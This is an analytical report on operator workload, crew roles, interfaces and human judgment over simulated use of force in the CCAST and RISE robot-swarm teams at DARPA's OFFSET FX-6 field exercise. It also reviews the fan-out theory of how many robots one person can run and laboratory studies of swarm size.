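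When a CCAST robot can't find a clear route, it reports a blockage and restarts its search after ten seconds. After three failed attempts, it restarts the whole planning process. A blocked drone has to hover while it does this, which drains its battery.

In the first hour of the 16 November shift, drones reported 241 blockages of up to one minute, 195 of which lasted less than thirty seconds. Very few blockages lasted longer than a minute, so many probably cleared before Commander 2 could do much about them. Thirty-one began at the initial launch, and only one began between 10:10 and 10:15, when most of the drones had already returned.

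Minutes with more orders tended to have more new blockages. The correlation was 0.45, so the number of orders accounts for about a fifth of the variation in blockages. Commander 2 also issued orders to clear blockages, so the blockages may have led to the orders rather than the reverse. Brown and Adams then ran the same mission plan twenty times in a simulator, without a commander to react to blockages, and found almost the same correlation (0.46). This suggests that sending out groups of robots causes blockages.

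The simulator predicted the timing of blockages quite well. Its minute-by-minute counts had a correlation of 0.82 with those from the real shift. But it did not include threats, so it showed many blockages around one heavily defended building where real drones had been neutralized before they could queue.

Before FX-6, Brown and Adams had also run 1,600 simulations of the opening surveys, half for Fort Campbell and half for Joint Base Lewis-McChord. Every run sent 60 drones to 12 buildings. The researchers varied the distance between drones in the launch area from two to five metres, and launched them all at once or in up to six waves, 90 seconds apart. For Fort Campbell, they also compared a square grid with a hexagonal one.

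At Fort Campbell, drones placed four or five metres apart spent less total time blocked than those placed two or three metres apart. Three waves worked better than one, but six did not. With too many waves, new drones can meet earlier ones on their way back. The hexagonal grid fitted more drones into the same space but caused more congestion.

The two-metre layout produced the fewest separate blockages because drones got stuck for a long time near the launch area. Drones with more room between them reached the town, where they had more opportunities for brief conflicts. Counting blockages without timing them would therefore have wrongly made the two-metre layout look best.

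The number of drones was the same in every run, so these differences came entirely from how the team arranged and launched the drones. A commander might therefore have a lower workload with a well-spaced swarm of 100 than with a crowded swarm of 60. Brown and Adams did not test this directly, because they never varied the number of drones or measured a commander's workload.

Their study also helps explain why real and simulated robots are not equivalent in a vehicle count. In shifts that mixed the two, simulated drones could not block real ones. The 30 simulated vehicles that joined on 16 November increased the number of vehicles Commander 2 had to manage but did not add to the congestion over the launch area.

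### An experiment to isolate the effect of numbers

A useful experiment would separate the number of robots from the number of problems they cause. If each robot needs help independently of the others, the average demand on the commander is:

requests per minute = number of robots ÷ average minutes between requests from each robot

A hundred robots that each need help every 100 minutes generate one request a minute. So do 25 robots that each need help every 25 minutes. If the larger swarm still produces higher workload, its size must matter apart from the number of interruptions. The experiment could use four conditions:

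| Swarm size | One request a minute | Four requests a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 25 robots | Each needs help every 25 minutes | Each needs help every 6¼ minutes |
| 100 robots | Each needs help every 100 minutes | Each needs help every 25 minutes |

Comparing the two rows within a column would show the effect of size alone. Comparing 25 robots that need help every 25 minutes with 100 equally reliable ones would show the effect of enlarging a swarm without improving its robots. FX-6 could not distinguish these effects.

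Each participant would work in all four conditions, with the same town, mission length and set of buildings. Four conditions can come in 24 orders, so 24 participants could each have a different one. The order matters because Hunt and colleagues found that the size of the previous swarm can affect ratings of the current one. The participants should be trained operators who did not build the system, and their headsets should contain eye trackers.

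CCAST's simulator would be a sensible place to start because it can already model blockages, though researchers would need to add threats and realistic faults. They should also record how many targets each participant finds and how long a stuck robot goes unnoticed, because a commander who overlooks problems may report a comfortable workload. They could then run a smaller set of real flights, perhaps with 25 and 75 drones at the same spacing, to check whether the simulated results hold outdoors.

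## The second team's evidence: one operator and 174 robots

RISE had the largest real swarm that either team reported under one person's control at FX-6. By the end of the event, according to Taranta and colleagues, one user was controlling 84 aircraft and 90 rovers at once. They report no measure of that person's workload from sensors, ratings or interviews. Their account therefore shows that one person held the operator's post while 174 robots were in use. It does not show how hard the work was, which depends partly on how much of it other people did.

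### Drawing an order

RISE's swarm operator used a laptop and mouse on the roof of a building at the southern edge of the mock town. Williamson, Taranta and colleagues (2023) say in *Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces* that most of the town was visible from there. CCAST's commanders wore headsets and saw only a virtual version of the town.

To give an order, the operator draws its symbol on a three-dimensional map. A circle, for example, means "scan this area from above". Recognition software matches the stroke to stored examples and replaces it with an icon. An order to scan a building applies to the building nearest the icon. The operator can click on the icon to change the altitude or the number of robots before sending the order. Each robot answers with a bid based on its distance from the job, its battery and its condition, and a central program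 called PyC2 picks the winners. As with CCAST's dispatcher, the operator doesn't have to name robots, but can restrict an order to particular ones by drawing a loop around them.

The operator can also link icons into a chain, so that one order starts when the previous one succeeds. Taranta and colleagues describe an opening plan from FX-6 that worked this way. A timer with no delay sent three fixed-wing aircraft to scan the town from high up. A minute later, a second timer started three lower scans by quadcopters (drones with four rotors). After another minute, a third timer sent rovers along set routes to two zones in the north.

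The plan used nine tactics and fourteen supporting shapes, such as routes and boundaries. Three of the nine tactics must be the timers, so only six orders moved robots. Taranta and colleagues say this was enough to deploy every available robot, though they don't give the number. The plan illustrates how little an operator may need to do to launch a large swarm, although some of the work came earlier. The map didn't show trees, for instance, so the operator had to draw no-go zones around them by hand.

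### What the 174 robots were doing

RISE brought 158 quadcopters, 19 fixed-wing aircraft and 97 rovers to Fort Campbell, 274 robots in all. The record swarm of 174 included 93% of the rovers but only 47% of the aircraft. Rovers run longer on a battery and can stay parked once they reach their zone. Taranta and colleagues don't say whether parked rovers counted towards the 174. They report that hardware errors and insufficient automation sometimes left the operator unable to create new work for the swarm, so robots sat idle.

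Runs lasted up to three and a half hours, and the team used thirteen tactics over the event, two of them with simulated sensors. In a run with 100 robots, the swarm detected about 600 of DARPA's tagged objects in the first twenty minutes. No one has published a count of the orders the operator issued in a run that could be compared with the 147 tactics per shift that Walker and colleagues give for CCAST. Taranta and colleagues also do not report how long all 174 robots stayed in use or how many failed.

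A swarm of this size was also unusual for RISE. Williamson and colleagues describe normal runs at FX-6 with forty aircraft and twenty rovers, and stress tests with nearly a hundred robots. Taranta is an author of both papers, so the figure of 174 probably comes from one or a few runs late in the event. One likely source is the joint shift with CCAST on 18 November, when RISE had 181 robots.

An operator's workload depends on the mission as well as the number of robots. RISE mostly took part in the opening phase, when the swarm spreads out and gathers information. Its rovers could not locate themselves or sense their surroundings precisely enough to enter buildings, which the later phases required. CCAST's commanders had to direct individual robots most often in those later phases, so the RISE operator may have had an easier job with 174 robots than a CCAST commander had with far fewer. Taranta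 and colleagues expect that more capable robots would have meant more tactics, especially for coordinating assaults and securing buildings.

Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm of 130 robots* describes a CCAST demonstration at the same event. None of the twelve shifts with workload data had one person commanding that many real robots. Neither team, then, has a workload measurement from its largest swarm demonstration.

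### Five roles and about fourteen people

RISE's crew settled into five roles over the field exercises. The swarm commander sets the objectives, makes the plan and changes it as information comes in, but sends no orders to the robots. The swarm operator turns the plan into tactics, reports what the swarm finds and suggests what to do next. A swarm health engineer watches the network and the condition of each robot, and tries to repair faults remotely. A field operations officer manages launches, recoveries, maintenance and safety, and leads the field support staff who handle the robots.

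According to Taranta and colleagues, each role reflects how much responsibility "one person could handle without overloading the individual". This is the closest they come to a finding about workload, and it is based on the team's experience, with no data given. It still counts against the broadest reading of their result, that one person could run the swarm alone, because the team concluded that commanding, operating and fault-finding were too much for one person.

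At FX-6, each of the first four roles had one person, and eight or nine people worked in field support. An engineer from Rajant, which made the radios, helped with the network, bringing the total to thirteen or fourteen. The table compares how the two teams divided the work. Its information on CCAST's shifts comes from Adams and colleagues.

| Work | RISE | CCAST |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the swarm does next | Swarm commander | Swarm commander, with instructions from the team leader |
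| Turning decisions into orders | Swarm operator | Swarm commander |
| Dealing with faults in robots, software and network | Health engineer and Rajant engineer | Dispatcher technician and other team members, sometimes the swarm commander |
| Setting out robots and changing batteries | Field operations officer and field support | Ground crew, often with the off-shift commander |
| Watching for safety | Field support | Safety spotters |
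| Passing messages between command post and field | Swarm commander and field operations officer | Experimenter at the commander's table |

RISE's single operator enters the orders, while CCAST's also makes many of the decisions behind them and occasionally repairs the system. RISE had 174 robots per operator, but only 58 for each of the three people in the command group and 12 or 13 for each person on the whole crew.

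One can reasonably count only the operator, because Taranta and colleagues compare their result with the current practice of one soldier per robot, which also leaves out the officer who assigns the mission and the mechanic who maintains the machine. For an army working out how many trained operators it needs, 174 robots to one operator is the relevant figure, provided that the rest of the crew doesn't grow with the swarm.

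The health engineer is harder to leave out, because the operator can hand this person work such as investigating an error or commanding an individual robot. CCAST's commanders did some of this themselves, and the longest period of overload in the workload study came while Commander 2 was struggling with a faulty system. A full-time health engineer would probably have taken over some of that work.

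RISE may have had fewer network faults. Its robots relayed messages for one another over a mesh network, so losing one radio didn't cut off the rest, whereas CCAST's robots all depended on a connection to its LTE network. But if RISE's PyC2 program failed, nobody could command the swarm.

Dividing the work also requires more conversation. The RISE operator had to listen to a commander, report back and make recommendations, and CCAST's commanders complained about this sort of interruption. Nobody has measured whether a separate commander saves the operator more thinking than the extra conversation requires.

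#### A second person who could give orders

In RISE's normal runs at FX-6, both the operator on the roof and a field operator on the ground could task the swarm. Williamson and colleagues describe the field operator using a HoloLens 2, an augmented-reality headset that draws virtual objects over the wearer's view of the real world. The field operator once noticed that the swarm had barely covered one building and drew an "S" in the air to send nearby idle robots to scan it.

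Taranta and colleagues do not list the field operator as a separate role, and neither paper establishes whether this person gave any orders during the 174-robot run. One person may well have issued every order in that run, but "one operator" is too simple a description of how RISE usually worked. Williamson and colleagues conclude that their interfaces let "a small team" command a large swarm, which fits their evidence better.

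The engineers who wrote the software were also there to help, which an infantry platoon could not count on. During the exercise, the team decided that drones with low batteries should fly to a common recovery point instead of landing wherever there was space. The engineers rewrote the landing tactic and tested it in simulation within two hours, then used it the same day with more than seventy aircraft.

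#### Which jobs might disappear

Taranta and colleagues expect swarms to need less field support as the technology matures. They attribute the field operations officer role to the conditions of the experiments, which included short-lived batteries and strict safety rules. They expect the other three roles to remain in some form. A platoon or company leader would act as commander, a soldier with a specialty like today's drone operators have would run the swarm, and the health engineer would come from one of the Army's engineering specialties.

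Even in this forecast, two specialists work alongside the officer, which is one specialist for every 87 robots in a swarm of 174. The forecast also assumes much more reliable machines than either team had. RISE's crew had to repair damaged sensors and motors throughout the event, and calibrating the flight controllers was a persistent nuisance.

One machine at FX-6 did take over part of the ground crew's job. Sentien Robotics, a smaller OFFSET contractor, built a trailer called the Hive that stores drones, charges them and lifts them to two pads on its roof. RISE sent drones from the Hive on missions and had them land on it again to recharge. But with only two pads, the drones would soon have to queue. A swarm of 174 needs a mass launch, and Taranta and colleagues think the Hive is better suited to keeping a few drones in the air for a long time than to launching dozens at once.

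### What guests made of the interfaces

The RISE operator was an expert, like CCAST's commanders. About 15 military personnel and researchers also tried the interfaces at FX-4, and about 30 did at FX-6. Williamson and colleagues collected their comments, which the regular operators wrote down at FX-4. The team gave these visitors no standard tasks, recorded no times or error rates and used no workload scale. The comments are useful to designers, but they aren't enough to estimate how many robots a newcomer can handle.

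Guests tried two interfaces, one for sketching and one on a HoloLens. The sketch interface runs on a laptop or tablet, and guests greatly preferred drawing with a stylus to using a mouse, which the regular operator used at FX-6. The HoloLens interface lets the wearer draw a symbol in the air, or pinch towards a building and speak the order. At FX-4, the team used it only to display information, because a second operator might have strained the already heavily loaded network. By FX-6, the wearer carried a radio and could task the swarm, although the team tested only orders that applied to buildings.

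The gestures caused the most trouble. The software had learned from the regular operators' drawing and nearly always recognized it, but it often misread the guests' gestures or didn't respond to them. Many guests asked for a button instead. "I like the interface when it works," one of them said. Others couldn't remember the gestures. Taranta and colleagues report that their own team sometimes forgot them too, because everyone used the ones the engineers had happened to choose.

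Williamson and colleagues reply that a real operator would train the software beforehand, and that buttons for so many commands would clutter the screen. Training would probably help. Taranta and colleagues put the recognizer's accuracy at 95% for flat drawings when it has learned from two examples of each symbol drawn by other people. If errors were independent, the recognizer would still have a 37% chance of misreading at least one of nine symbols.

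On the map, the operator can easily correct a mistake by erasing the wrong icon before sending the order. With default settings, the headset sends an order as soon as it recognizes one. Guests also had to keep their hands away from their faces to avoid giving orders by accident, and one complained of drawing in the wrong place, saying, "Now there's a tactic at my feet."

Williamson and colleagues report that the guests whose gestures failed found the system stressful. They still conclude that the sketch interface lets a person process the swarm's information with "minimal cognitive load". That may be true for a practised operator, but they have no measurement to show it.

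Taranta and colleagues also launched up to a hundred robots at once to test whether the regular operator could stay in command. They call the test a success because the operator processed the information and directed the swarm effectively, but they give no score or standard for either. Communication problems appeared only in these stress tests, so the larger swarms may have caused them. They say a full user study in simulation will be worthwhile once the tactics in development are ready.

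### Orders that stay the same size

Another OFFSET group tried to make the operator's instructions independent of the number of robots. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2022) develops the method behind the tablet on which a user shaded parts of a map. Each robot works out its own path from the shading, so the user draws the same thing for five robots as for fifty, the largest simulated swarm tested.

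This keeps one kind of order from getting longer as robots are added, as RISE's area scans do less formally. The operator's workload may still grow, because a larger swarm of equally reliable robots has more breakdowns. With CCAST, Walker and colleagues repeatedly saw individual robots' failures put extra stress on the commander and take up attention that the swarm's automation was supposed to save.

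## Situation awareness, mission success and decisions to use force

A comfortable workload can mean that the swarm is under control or that the commander has lost track of it. To tell which, researchers need to test what the commander knows or score how well the mission goes.

At FX-6, Adams and colleagues measured workload with sensors and collected self-ratings of workload, stress and fatigue. They call the results "human performance" data, but the term here covers the commander's condition, not what the swarm achieved. They did not test situation awareness or score the missions, though they report in the abstract that the commanders successfully completed them.

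### How to test what a commander knows

Researchers often measure situation awareness by pausing the task. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the researcher freezes a simulation at an unexpected moment, blanks the screen and asks factual questions, such as where the drones are, which ones are stuck and which will need a new battery first. The score is the share of answers that match the simulator's data.

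The alternative is to ask questions while the task continues and the display stays on. Researchers usually time the answers as well as check them, because a person who is following events knows the answer or where to look for it. This disrupts the task less than pausing it, but answering adds work.

*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) sets out a SAGAT test for a person helping 20 simulated robots search for a target. The robots can find the target themselves, and the person uses a tablet to keep them out of areas that would disable them. The questions cover six topics:

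- where the active robots and the target are
- how the robots are moving
- how far the search has progressed
- what the moving obstacles are doing
- which robots are lost
- which robots are trapped.

The number of disabled robots also gives a measure of how well the person did the job.

The last two topics match some of the hardest moments at FX-6. At 10:43 on 16 November, Commander 2 was trying to work out how many robots were active and how many were neutralized. An experimenter could have asked for both numbers and compared the answers with the system's log.

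Pausing would not have worked outdoors, because eighty drones with ten to twenty minutes of battery would have kept running while the display was frozen. It would have been easy in the hotel sessions, where the whole swarm was simulated. At the training site, the experimenter already interrupted the commander about every ten minutes for seven ratings, and could have replaced one or two of those ratings with factual questions. A robot that loses contact disappears from the log, so checking the answers would have required someone on the ground to confirm whether it had crashed.

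### Indirect evidence of what the commanders knew

Without such a test, the best evidence comes from the system's limits. The most basic limit was that the commander could not see the robots and depended on their reported positions. Commander 1 recalled "flying blind" when those reports were at least half a minute old. In that time, a drone flying at five metres a second, a modest speed chosen for illustration, could have moved 150 metres from its symbol. That is about half the width of the mock town, which Taranta and colleagues put at about 305 metres.

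Delays that long were a fault, but gaps in contact were routine, and robots always lost contact indoors. The commander therefore had no live information from inside buildings, where the later phases of the mission were supposed to lead.

Many robots were neutralized early in a mission, which added to the uncertainty. A drone flew home whether it had finished its survey or been hit halfway through, and until the commander found out which had happened, it was hard to know how much of the town the swarm had searched.

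Walker and colleagues explain that the headset's field of view is much narrower than normal human vision, so a commander who moved in close to direct one rover could see less of the rest of the town. The audio alerts were supposed to make up for this, but commanders often ignored them.

I3 often received hundreds of updates a second, far more than anyone could read, so its designers had to decide beforehand what the commander would see. It showed threats at any viewing distance, showed civilians only when the commander's viewpoint was very close, and hid navigation markers. The commander could override this filter and display everything, but this crowded the map.

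However, commanders sometimes spotted faulty robots that the dispatcher had missed, and Commander 1 thought that tools added during FX-6 had improved situation awareness. Walker and colleagues argue that commanding the swarm as a whole left time to survey the town, and that this knowledge was invaluable when the commander had to take over individual robots. But they admit that situation awareness was difficult to maintain consistently.

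The commanders probably had a good general picture in the opening phase and a less complete one later, as faults accumulated and they had to concentrate on single robots. It is impossible to say how incomplete it became. For RISE, Taranta and colleagues write that the operator maintained "sufficient situation awareness" over long runs, but they give no test result to support this.

### What counted as completing a mission

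Two descriptions of CCAST's success are hard to reconcile. Adams and colleagues say that the commanders completed the missions, while Walker and colleagues say of the same system that the operator could "generally achieve at least some of the scenario objectives each mission". Phillip Walker and Joshua Hamell co-wrote both papers. The second, more cautious description better fits the published accounts of individual shifts.

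Adams and colleagues describe three shifts in detail but don't report that the swarm secured a high-value target in any of them. On 17 November, most of the activity involved simulated vehicles, and the shift ended with Commander 2 trying to get unresponsive rovers to a building. On 18 November, Commander 2 was still trying to neutralize a fortified target in the last minutes of the shift. Other shifts may have gone better, but they don't report those outcomes.

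The aim also changed from day to day. On visitors' day, the team wanted as many robots as possible moving, and it deployed 81% of its working robots during the visit. On the afternoon of 18 November, DARPA wanted the largest swarm possible, and the two commanders deployed 58% of CCAST's real and simulated vehicles. These results are respectable given the radio failures, but they measure how many robots set off, not what the swarm found.

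A usable score would cover at least four things. The table compares them with what the teams' main papers report for FX-6.

| What to measure | What a score would need | What the teams report |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | Number found, out of the number present | RISE: about 600 detections in 20 minutes. CCAST: threats identified on every building in play, but no count |
| Errors | Threats missed, wrong targets engaged, civilians harmed | No counts |
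| Time | Minutes taken to reach each objective | RISE: a graph of detections over time. CCAST: shift lengths |
| Robots lost | Share neutralized, crashed or out of contact | Descriptions, but no totals |

RISE's 600 detections are the closest thing to a performance figure. The organisers put out 1,901 different tags, so if each detection was of a different tag, one operator's swarm of 100 robots found a little under a third of them in twenty minutes. The share of important objects the swarm found is less clear, because some objects carried several tags and others were building labels or harmless items. RISE's rovers also couldn't enter buildings.

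The organisers may hold much of the data needed to score mission performance properly. They knew where the tags were, and Taranta and colleagues credit the graph of detections and a map of the robots' paths to software run by the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, which organised the exercises for DARPA. Reanalysing the logs from that software could show whether detections slowed while commanders were overloaded. This would be cheaper than another field exercise and would help to establish whether a workload score of 60 is related to mission performance.

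The four measures should stay separate, because a commander can improve one while worsening another. Suppose a swarm of 50 robots finds 300 targets and loses 10 robots, while a swarm of 100 finds 400 targets and loses 50. With 50 more robots, the larger swarm finds only 100 more targets and loses 40 more robots. An army might prefer the first result, even though one person commands 100 robots in the second.

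### What perfect tags took out of the job

Because of the tags, the commander did not have to decide what a robot had seen. FX-6 used nested tags, with a small pattern inside a larger one. Taranta and colleagues explain that a robot could read the outer pattern from farther away, but that pattern typically indicated only that the robot had found a person or an object. The robot had to read the inner pattern to determine whether the find was harmless, hostile or friendly. RISE's robots mostly handled this step themselves.

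This resembles real identification in that a soldier may also have to get closer to find out who someone is, but the inner tag always gave a definite answer. The mission-planning display that Meyer and colleagues describe listed each detected object's type, such as "civilian" or "medic", its location and the rover that had found it. They mention no confidence level, which the tags made largely unnecessary.

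RISE's detection rate gives a sense of how much work this saved. Six hundred detections in twenty minutes is one every two seconds. Nobody could check them all. Suppose that only one in ten might be a hostile fighter, and that looking at a picture and deciding takes ten seconds:

checking time = 3 possible threats a minute × 10 seconds = 30 seconds a minute

The operator would spend half their time on identification before giving any orders. If the software checked everything instead and was right 98% of the time, it would make about twelve mistakes in those twenty minutes. All of these numbers except the detection rate are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on their exact values, because a larger swarm finds things faster and a person can't judge them much faster.

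Adams and colleagues expect that recognition errors, or a display of the software's confidence, may increase workload. They say they can only guess by how much, because that would depend on the error rate, the interface and the mission. They also think a commander could reasonably use a limited number of live video feeds, but expect even a few to raise workload.

CCAST's interface could show video in a window attached either to the commander's controller or to the robot on the sand table. The team tried this at earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and robots kept losing contact. Indoors there was no connection at all. So the FX-6 commanders were spared the work of watching video, but they also lacked the most obvious way to check a robot's report.

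A more realistic exercise would therefore both raise workload and make mistakes possible. Checking pictures would increase visual workload most, but the published scores use a fixed value for that component, so the same method would miss much of the increase.

### Who chose the targets

Identification matters most where robots might use force. CCAST's robots carried only simulated payloads, but the orders followed the pattern of a real attack, and some left the commander more to decide than others.

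The commander could select a known threat on the sand table and either name the robots to deal with it or let the dispatcher choose them. One ready-made order, "CoordinatedEngagement", sent vehicles to surround a point, lowered their altitude and then had them try to neutralize the threat. The software handled these movements after a person had picked the target.

A patrol order delegated more to the robots. According to Walker and colleagues, it told ground robots to follow a route, look for hazards and disarm any they found. The commander thus approved the action before anyone knew what the robots would meet. It is unclear whether the hazards to be disarmed included people. Walker and colleagues elsewhere count hostile fighters as hazards, although the word "disarm" suits bombs better than people.

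RISE's design similarly allows a program on a robot to break off the robot's journey and engage a threat when it detects one the robot can't escape. Taranta and colleagues give this as an example but do not report it happening at FX-6. RISE's ground robots made some attempts to engage hostile fighters there, but sensor and localization errors often prevented them from doing so.

The CCAST commander may not have decided what to attack. Adams and colleagues mention a team member who was responsible for the mission plan and tactics, and whose instructions the commander confirmed aloud. If that person chose a target, the commander's job was to carry out the choice correctly. The sensors recorded the commander's workload, but nobody measured the workload of the person giving the instructions.

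Because of the display's filter, a commander looking at the whole town would see a hostile fighter's icon but not the icon of a civilian standing next to the fighter, unless the commander moved closer or switched on the hidden icons. This was a sensible way to reduce clutter in an exercise about scale, but in a real attack it would hide information that a commander needs before approving the use of force. Neither of the two CCAST papers reports whether the scenario penalised a team for harming civilians or how often a robot engaged the wrong target.

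### The standard of human judgment

The US military's policy on such systems is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapon systems. Its central requirement is that designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This version dates from 25 January 2023, and The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, treats it as the standard under which the United States operates.

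The directive would probably not have covered the OFFSET robots, because the Department of Defense excludes unarmed platforms. It would cover an armed successor, and could also cover a swarm with non-lethal payloads, because it is not limited to lethal weapons.

"Appropriate" is hard to apply to a swarm because the directive sets no maximum number of robots per person and no minimum time for a decision. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the phrase from the 2012 version without clearing up its ambiguity. Officials could disagree about whether it requires a person to approve each target or just the patrol.

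Just Security explains that the Pentagon distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons. The first roughly corresponds to a "human in the loop" and the second to a "human on the loop". An order against a threat that the commander has selected looks semi-autonomous. A patrol that deals with threats as it finds them looks more like supervised autonomy, provided that the commander can follow events and step in. That supervision would be mostly nominal if the position data were half a minute old or a robot were out of contact behind a building.

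The directive also requires a weapon system to have demonstrated its performance and reliability "under realistic conditions", according to a summary by the Department of War (the Defense Department). FX-6 presented realistic difficulties with wind, batteries, radio failures and flying among buildings, but not with telling a fighter from a civilian. Workload scores from the exercise can't make up for that omission.

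Human control of weapons became an active political issue in 2026. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics raised concerns about speed at a hearing in Washington in September. A swarm that makes a detection every two seconds illustrates their concern, although the OFFSET programme never used real weapons.

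#### Two readings of delegation

A supporter of swarms can argue that command has always meant delegation. A company commander decides which building to take, when to attack and what the rules are, but doesn't approve every shot. On this view, the FX-6 commanders were working at the right level. They chose areas and priorities and left the details to the software, and the workload was mostly bearable, at least for experts. Approving every action by every robot would have overloaded them and probably made their decisions worse.

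The analogy is weak in one respect, because the soldiers under a company commander use their own judgment and can hold fire when a supposed gunman turns out to be carrying a broom, whereas CCAST's robots looked up a tag number in a table. DARPA had made the delegated decisions easy, so the commander's workload at FX-6 does not include the effort of making them well. If the robots had been deciding whom to shoot, a low workload might only have meant that nobody was checking their decisions.

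On the use of force, the critical reading fits the evidence better. FX-6 showed that one person can send a large swarm to search a town, with help and many interruptions. It did not test whether that person can judge attacks by the same swarm, and Adams and colleagues don't claim that it did. The future uses they name are civilian ones, such as inspecting infrastructure after a disaster, tracking wildfires and delivering goods. A mistaken identification matters in those jobs too, but a person can often send another drone to look again.

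A swarm commander would not necessarily judge worse than soldiers on the spot. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws on the experience of a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan to argue for human judgment, but the title is a reminder that people close to the fighting also make terrible mistakes. A fair test would put swarm commanders and infantry squads through the same buildings, with actors or images that are sometimes ambiguous, and count the civilians each group engaged, the threats it missed and the time it took. It should also vary how many possible targets appear per minute, since a commander who judges well at one a minute may start approving everything at ten.

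## What theory, laboratory and commercial studies add

In 2003, two computer scientists at Brigham Young University proposed a formula for how many robots one person can run. It gives about seven for robots that need attention every minute or so. The formula is still compatible with CCAST's swarms of about a hundred and RISE's 174, because a swarm commander can give one order to many robots. Experiments with simulated fleets are a stronger reason to doubt that one person can supervise so many. In one, pilots knew much less about their individual drones when flying ten than when flying five.

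### Fan-out

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) uses the term *fan-out* for the number of robots that one person can effectively operate at once. It estimates fan-out from *neglect time* and *interaction time*. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to work out what the robot is doing and give it new instructions.

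fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The extra 1 is the robot the person is dealing with while the others work unattended. If each robot takes 10 seconds of attention and can then safely be left for 60 seconds, the person has time for six others before returning to it, so the fan-out is seven. With 100 robots, each would have to work unattended for 990 seconds, or sixteen and a half minutes. CCAST's drones flew for ten to twenty minutes on a battery, so a commander working this way could have given each drone about one order per flight.

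If each 10-second order goes to ten robots at once, one person can run seven groups, or 70 robots, with the same 60 seconds of neglect time. With 100 robots in ten groups, each group has to operate alone for only 90 seconds. CCAST's commanders issued 147 tactics per shift at FX-6, or a little over one a minute in a two-hour shift. Giving 100 robots a separate order every ten minutes would have taken ten orders a minute.

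Group orders don't help much when robots break down individually. Suppose each of ten groups needs a 10-second order every five minutes, which takes a third of the commander's time. If each of the 100 robots also needs 10 seconds of individual help every twenty minutes, that takes another 83%, and the commander can no longer keep up. These numbers are invented, but the result matches the accounts of CCAST's commanders, who could manage orders to groups but not choosing or rescuing robots one by one.

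Olsen and Goodrich explain why a real team may handle fewer robots than the formula predicts. Someone with more robots has more to remember, so each interaction takes longer. A person who doesn't trust a robot will check on it sooner than necessary. The task area can also be too crowded for more robots to help. Robots that all start in one corner, for example, get in each other's way, as CCAST's drones did over the launch area.

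They also point out that a designer can increase neglect time just by slowing the robot down. Slower robots take longer to need help, so one person can run more of them, but each gets less done. Fan-out therefore means little without a measure of performance, which FX-6 lacked.

Researchers can measure fan-out directly by adding robots until performance stops improving. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood developed a version of the formula based on how long robots stay active. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the performance of Olsen and Wood's users in a simulated search levelled off at about eight robots. It also reports that some tasks have no such plateau, so eight is not a general human limit.

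### Command complexity

Fan-out treats each robot as a separate job, whereas *command complexity* describes how the operator's total effort grows with the size of the swarm. Taranta and colleagues use command complexity to explain the design of RISE. CCAST's commanders encountered all three kinds of growth in the table.

| How effort grows | General example | Example from CCAST |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | One order moves the whole swarm | Releasing a phase of the mission plan |
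| In proportion to the number of robots | Each robot needs its own order | Finding out which drones have failed |
| Faster than the number of robots | Robots need continual coordination with one another | Getting several rovers into position around a fortified target |

As an example of the last kind, Taranta and colleagues describe two vehicles pushing the corners of a box. The operator has to keep switching between them to stop the box from turning. With more vehicles, each can upset the work of all the others. Ten robots make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the team can more than quadruple the number of conflicts to watch for.

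They also cite a 2009 finding by Wang, Lewis and colleagues that one person could command eight to twelve robots at once. That finding came from a time when operators dealt with robots more or less individually, and Taranta and colleagues took it as a reason to give orders to groups. RISE's 174 robots do not refute it, because commanding groups is a different job from commanding robots individually.

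The older limit can return mid-mission. When CCAST's commanders stopped trusting the automatic choice of robots, or had to guide a rover to a doorway, their effort again grew with the number of robots. A swarm's fan-out can be a hundred during the opening survey and five or ten an hour later.

### Swarm size in the laboratory

A large swarm may feel harder to control than a small one even when giving an order takes the same effort for any number of robots. Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues (2024) tested this with real robots in *From One to Many*. Eighteen people, all under 30, sat beside a 2.2 by 1.6 metre arena and tried to keep small wheeled robots from driving out of it. Their only control was a button that made every moving robot turn.

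The arena always held fifteen robots, of which between one and fifteen moved. Each participant tried eight different numbers of moving robots for one, three and five minutes, in random order. They rated the task as harder and felt more emotionally aroused when more robots were moving. Small increases often made no statistically reliable difference to the difficulty ratings. There was none among three, five and seven moving robots, or between nine and eleven, eleven and thirteen, or thirteen and fifteen.

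Pressing the button took no more effort with fifteen robots than with one, so the extra difficulty must have come from watching the robots and deciding when to press it. Some of that difficulty may be specific to this task, because turning every robot to save one can send another towards the edge, and this becomes more likely as the number of robots grows. Kaduk and colleagues analysed only the participants' ratings, not how many robots escaped. More robots made the task more absorbing as well as harder, so a higher difficulty rating does not necessarily mean people were doing badly.

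Hunt and colleagues measured accuracy in online experiments where participants watched short clips and named the colour of a drone that had vanished. Sixteen people saw swarms of 4 to 20 simulated drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two between clips. Another eighteen saw swarms of 8 to 24, with changes of up to sixteen.

Small changes in swarm size affected the workload ratings more than accuracy. When the size changed by eight drones, the effect on the ratings faded, but people became less accurate after an increase and more accurate after a decrease. Someone whose swarm suddenly grows may therefore perform worse without reporting a higher workload than usual for a swarm of that size.

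This result needs to be replicated. Hunt and colleagues describe patterns in their graphs and give no significance tests. Their prediction about large jumps also changed. In the introduction to the April 2026 preprint, they predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from its usual level for that swarm size. In the version published in July, they predicted a return towards that level, which is what they found. The preprint's abstract already mentioned such a "reset", so the change may only correct an inconsistency, but it is safer to treat the finding as exploratory.

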